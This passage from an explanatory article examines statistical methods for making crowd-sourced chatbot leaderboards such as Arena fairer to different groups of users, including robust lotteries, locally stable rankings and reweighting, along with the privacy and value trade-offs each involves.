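| Maximal lottery: Model 1 (45%), Model 2 (9%), Model 3 (45%) | 34% | 39% |
| Robust lottery: Model 1 (67%), Model 2 (33%) | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery guarantees 40% in both languages, and no other mix can guarantee more. It includes Model 2, even though both groups prefer Model 1, because Model 2 does well against Model 3, which beats Model 1 among Spanish speakers. The lottery never picks Model 3 itself.

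The calculation can also give partial protection. The user sets how far the groups' shares of the votes might differ from those in the data. Setting this to zero gives the ordinary maximal lottery, while setting it to the maximum protects against every possible mix of groups.

On Arena's votes from April to July 2025, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With full protection for voters in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues tested the lotteries on the 20% of votes they had set aside. As they increased protection, the win rate rose in the worst-served group and fell modestly in the best-served groups. They found the same pattern for ethnic groups in HUMAINE.

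The robust lottery's win rate also dropped less on new votes. On Arena, the maximal lottery's overall win rate was about 6 percentage points lower in the test than in the data used to choose the mix, compared with about 2 points for the fully protected lottery. But it is uncertain exactly which models belong in the mix. When the researchers repeated the calculation on 200 resampled versions of the votes, o3 also received some of the probability.

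Lotteries have two practical advantages over a Bradley-Terry ranking. A company can set a cost limit, which matters because the models in this test ranged from $0.10 to $15 per million input tokens. Lotteries are also harder to distort by adding many variants of one model to an arena. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding variants that are no better than the original against any opponent leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged. A company could still benefit if a variant got a lucky score, because that variant would look better than the original.

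It is less clear how a buyer should use a lottery. A company could send each user to a random model in the stated proportions, but users would often get a model they like less than another in the mix. It would usually be better to treat the result as a shortlist and let people choose, although the calculation isn't designed for that. In the example, a shortlist of Models 1 and 2 would leave out the model that most Spanish speakers prefer to Model 1.

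### Leave no large group out of the top places

Haghtalab and colleagues start from the shortlist instead. They keep a single ranking but require its top places to include something for every large group of users. They use a condition called local stability, which applies to the top k models, whatever number k is:

share of users who prefer some excluded model to all of the top k ≤ 1/k

For a top three, no excluded model may be preferred to all three by more than a third of users. For a top ten, the limit is a tenth. The share is calculated separately for each excluded model.

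The Bradley-Terry ranking fails this test in their six-model example, where 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. The 40% are more than a third of users, and they prefer f to all of the top three (a, b and c). Moving f up to third place is enough to pass the test, because everyone then has their favourite in the top three. Models a and b can stay in the top two because 40% is below the limit for two places, which is half of users.

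To build such a ranking, the researchers' method first chooses a small set of models and finds the users whom that set serves badly. It then chooses more models for those users and repeats. The proof guarantees only that the share of dissatisfied users is at most about 16 times the limit. As many as 80% of users could prefer the same excluded model to everything in a top 20, and the proof guarantees nothing for a top 16 or shorter. The guarantee for a full ranking is at least four times weaker. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on how it performs in practice.

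Haghtalab and colleagues tested it in a simulation based on Arena's votes. They used the 20 highest-ranked models and treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of users. Each simulated user's ranking was a random variation on the Bradley-Terry ranking for that category. The new methods passed the condition every time. The standard ranking failed it for the top four and the top five when users stayed close to their group's ranking. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it always passed.

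This shows that the standard ranking can leave out a large group even when the preferences are fairly realistic, but it doesn't show that Arena's ranking leaves out a large group of real people. Prompt categories are a poor substitute for groups of users, because the same person may ask for both a poem and help with code.

Arena also couldn't apply the method to the votes it already has, because the site would have to choose which models each person compares based on that person's earlier votes. The number of comparisons each person must make grows with the number of models, and Arena's users have averaged only a few votes each, so the method would suit a paid panel better than a public website. It also assumes that each person always prefers the same model in a pair, whatever they ask.

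### Privacy, stereotypes and the need for one number

Many of these corrections need personal information, some of it sensitive, such as politics or ethnicity. Scale AI uses software to remove names and contact details from messages before its researchers analyse them, and its minimum of 100 users per group makes individuals harder to identify. That minimum also rules out results for the smallest groups, which may be the ones the overall ranking serves worst. Locally stable rankings don't require anyone to state their background, but the site has to link several votes to the same person, which is also a privacy risk.

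Group rankings may also encourage people to assume that individuals share their group's preferences. A company could give its older staff one chatbot and its younger staff another, although age predicts very little about which one any individual prefers. This is a good argument against assigning models by group, but a weaker one against reweighting, which uses group averages to correct the overall result and doesn't involve predicting individual preferences.

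Choosing the target population is a value judgement. Arena knows the language of each prompt, so it could roughly halve the weight of English votes to match English speakers' estimated share of internet users. It could also aim to represent chatbot users, or people who can't yet afford a chatbot, and each choice might produce a different ranking. A fully protected robust lottery also involves a judgement. In the Arena test, the mix had to protect Chinese and English prompts equally, even though Chinese prompts accounted for 7% of the votes and English ones for 71%.

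Leaving the votes unweighted is also a choice about whom the ranking represents, because it then represents whoever voted most. A site can at least state its target population and publish the unweighted ranking next to the corrected one. If the order of two models depends on the target, readers should know that before relying on the ranking.

A company that can afford only one chatbot has to weigh its employees' preferences against each other, and a dozen group rankings won't do that. It doesn't need the same ranking as every other company, though, and could reweight the votes to match its own staff and tasks if the site recorded enough about the voters. One participant in the study by Jung and colleagues would use their tool in a similar way, by agreeing on priorities with the team and then using the ranking to explain the choice of model.

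### Which remedy for which problem?

How to correct a ranking depends on whether the votes reflect taste, an unrepresentative mix of raters, or error, and the wrong correction can make the ranking worse.

| Problem | Remedies that suit it | Remedies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Rankings by group or topic, robust lotteries, locally stable rankings | Scoring raters by how much they agree with the majority |
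| Unrepresentative mix | Quotas and reweighting | More votes from the same crowd |
| Error | Checking answers, raters who know the subject, tests with known answers | Reweighting, rankings by group |

A ranking for one group can make that group's mistakes look like legitimate preferences. Scoring raters by agreement can reduce the effect of careless clicks, but it should not be used to decide whose taste counts. Chen and colleagues use unchanged models to correct for voters becoming stricter over time, which is a different problem.

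Reweighting is the easiest of these remedies to add to an existing arena, but the site must first find out who its voters are. Arena could ask a random sample of them a few optional questions about age, country, work and chatbot use. Some would refuse, and the sample would miss people who never visit the site, but the answers would still show whether the groups that cast too many votes prefer different models. If they don't, reweighting would make little difference to the ranking.
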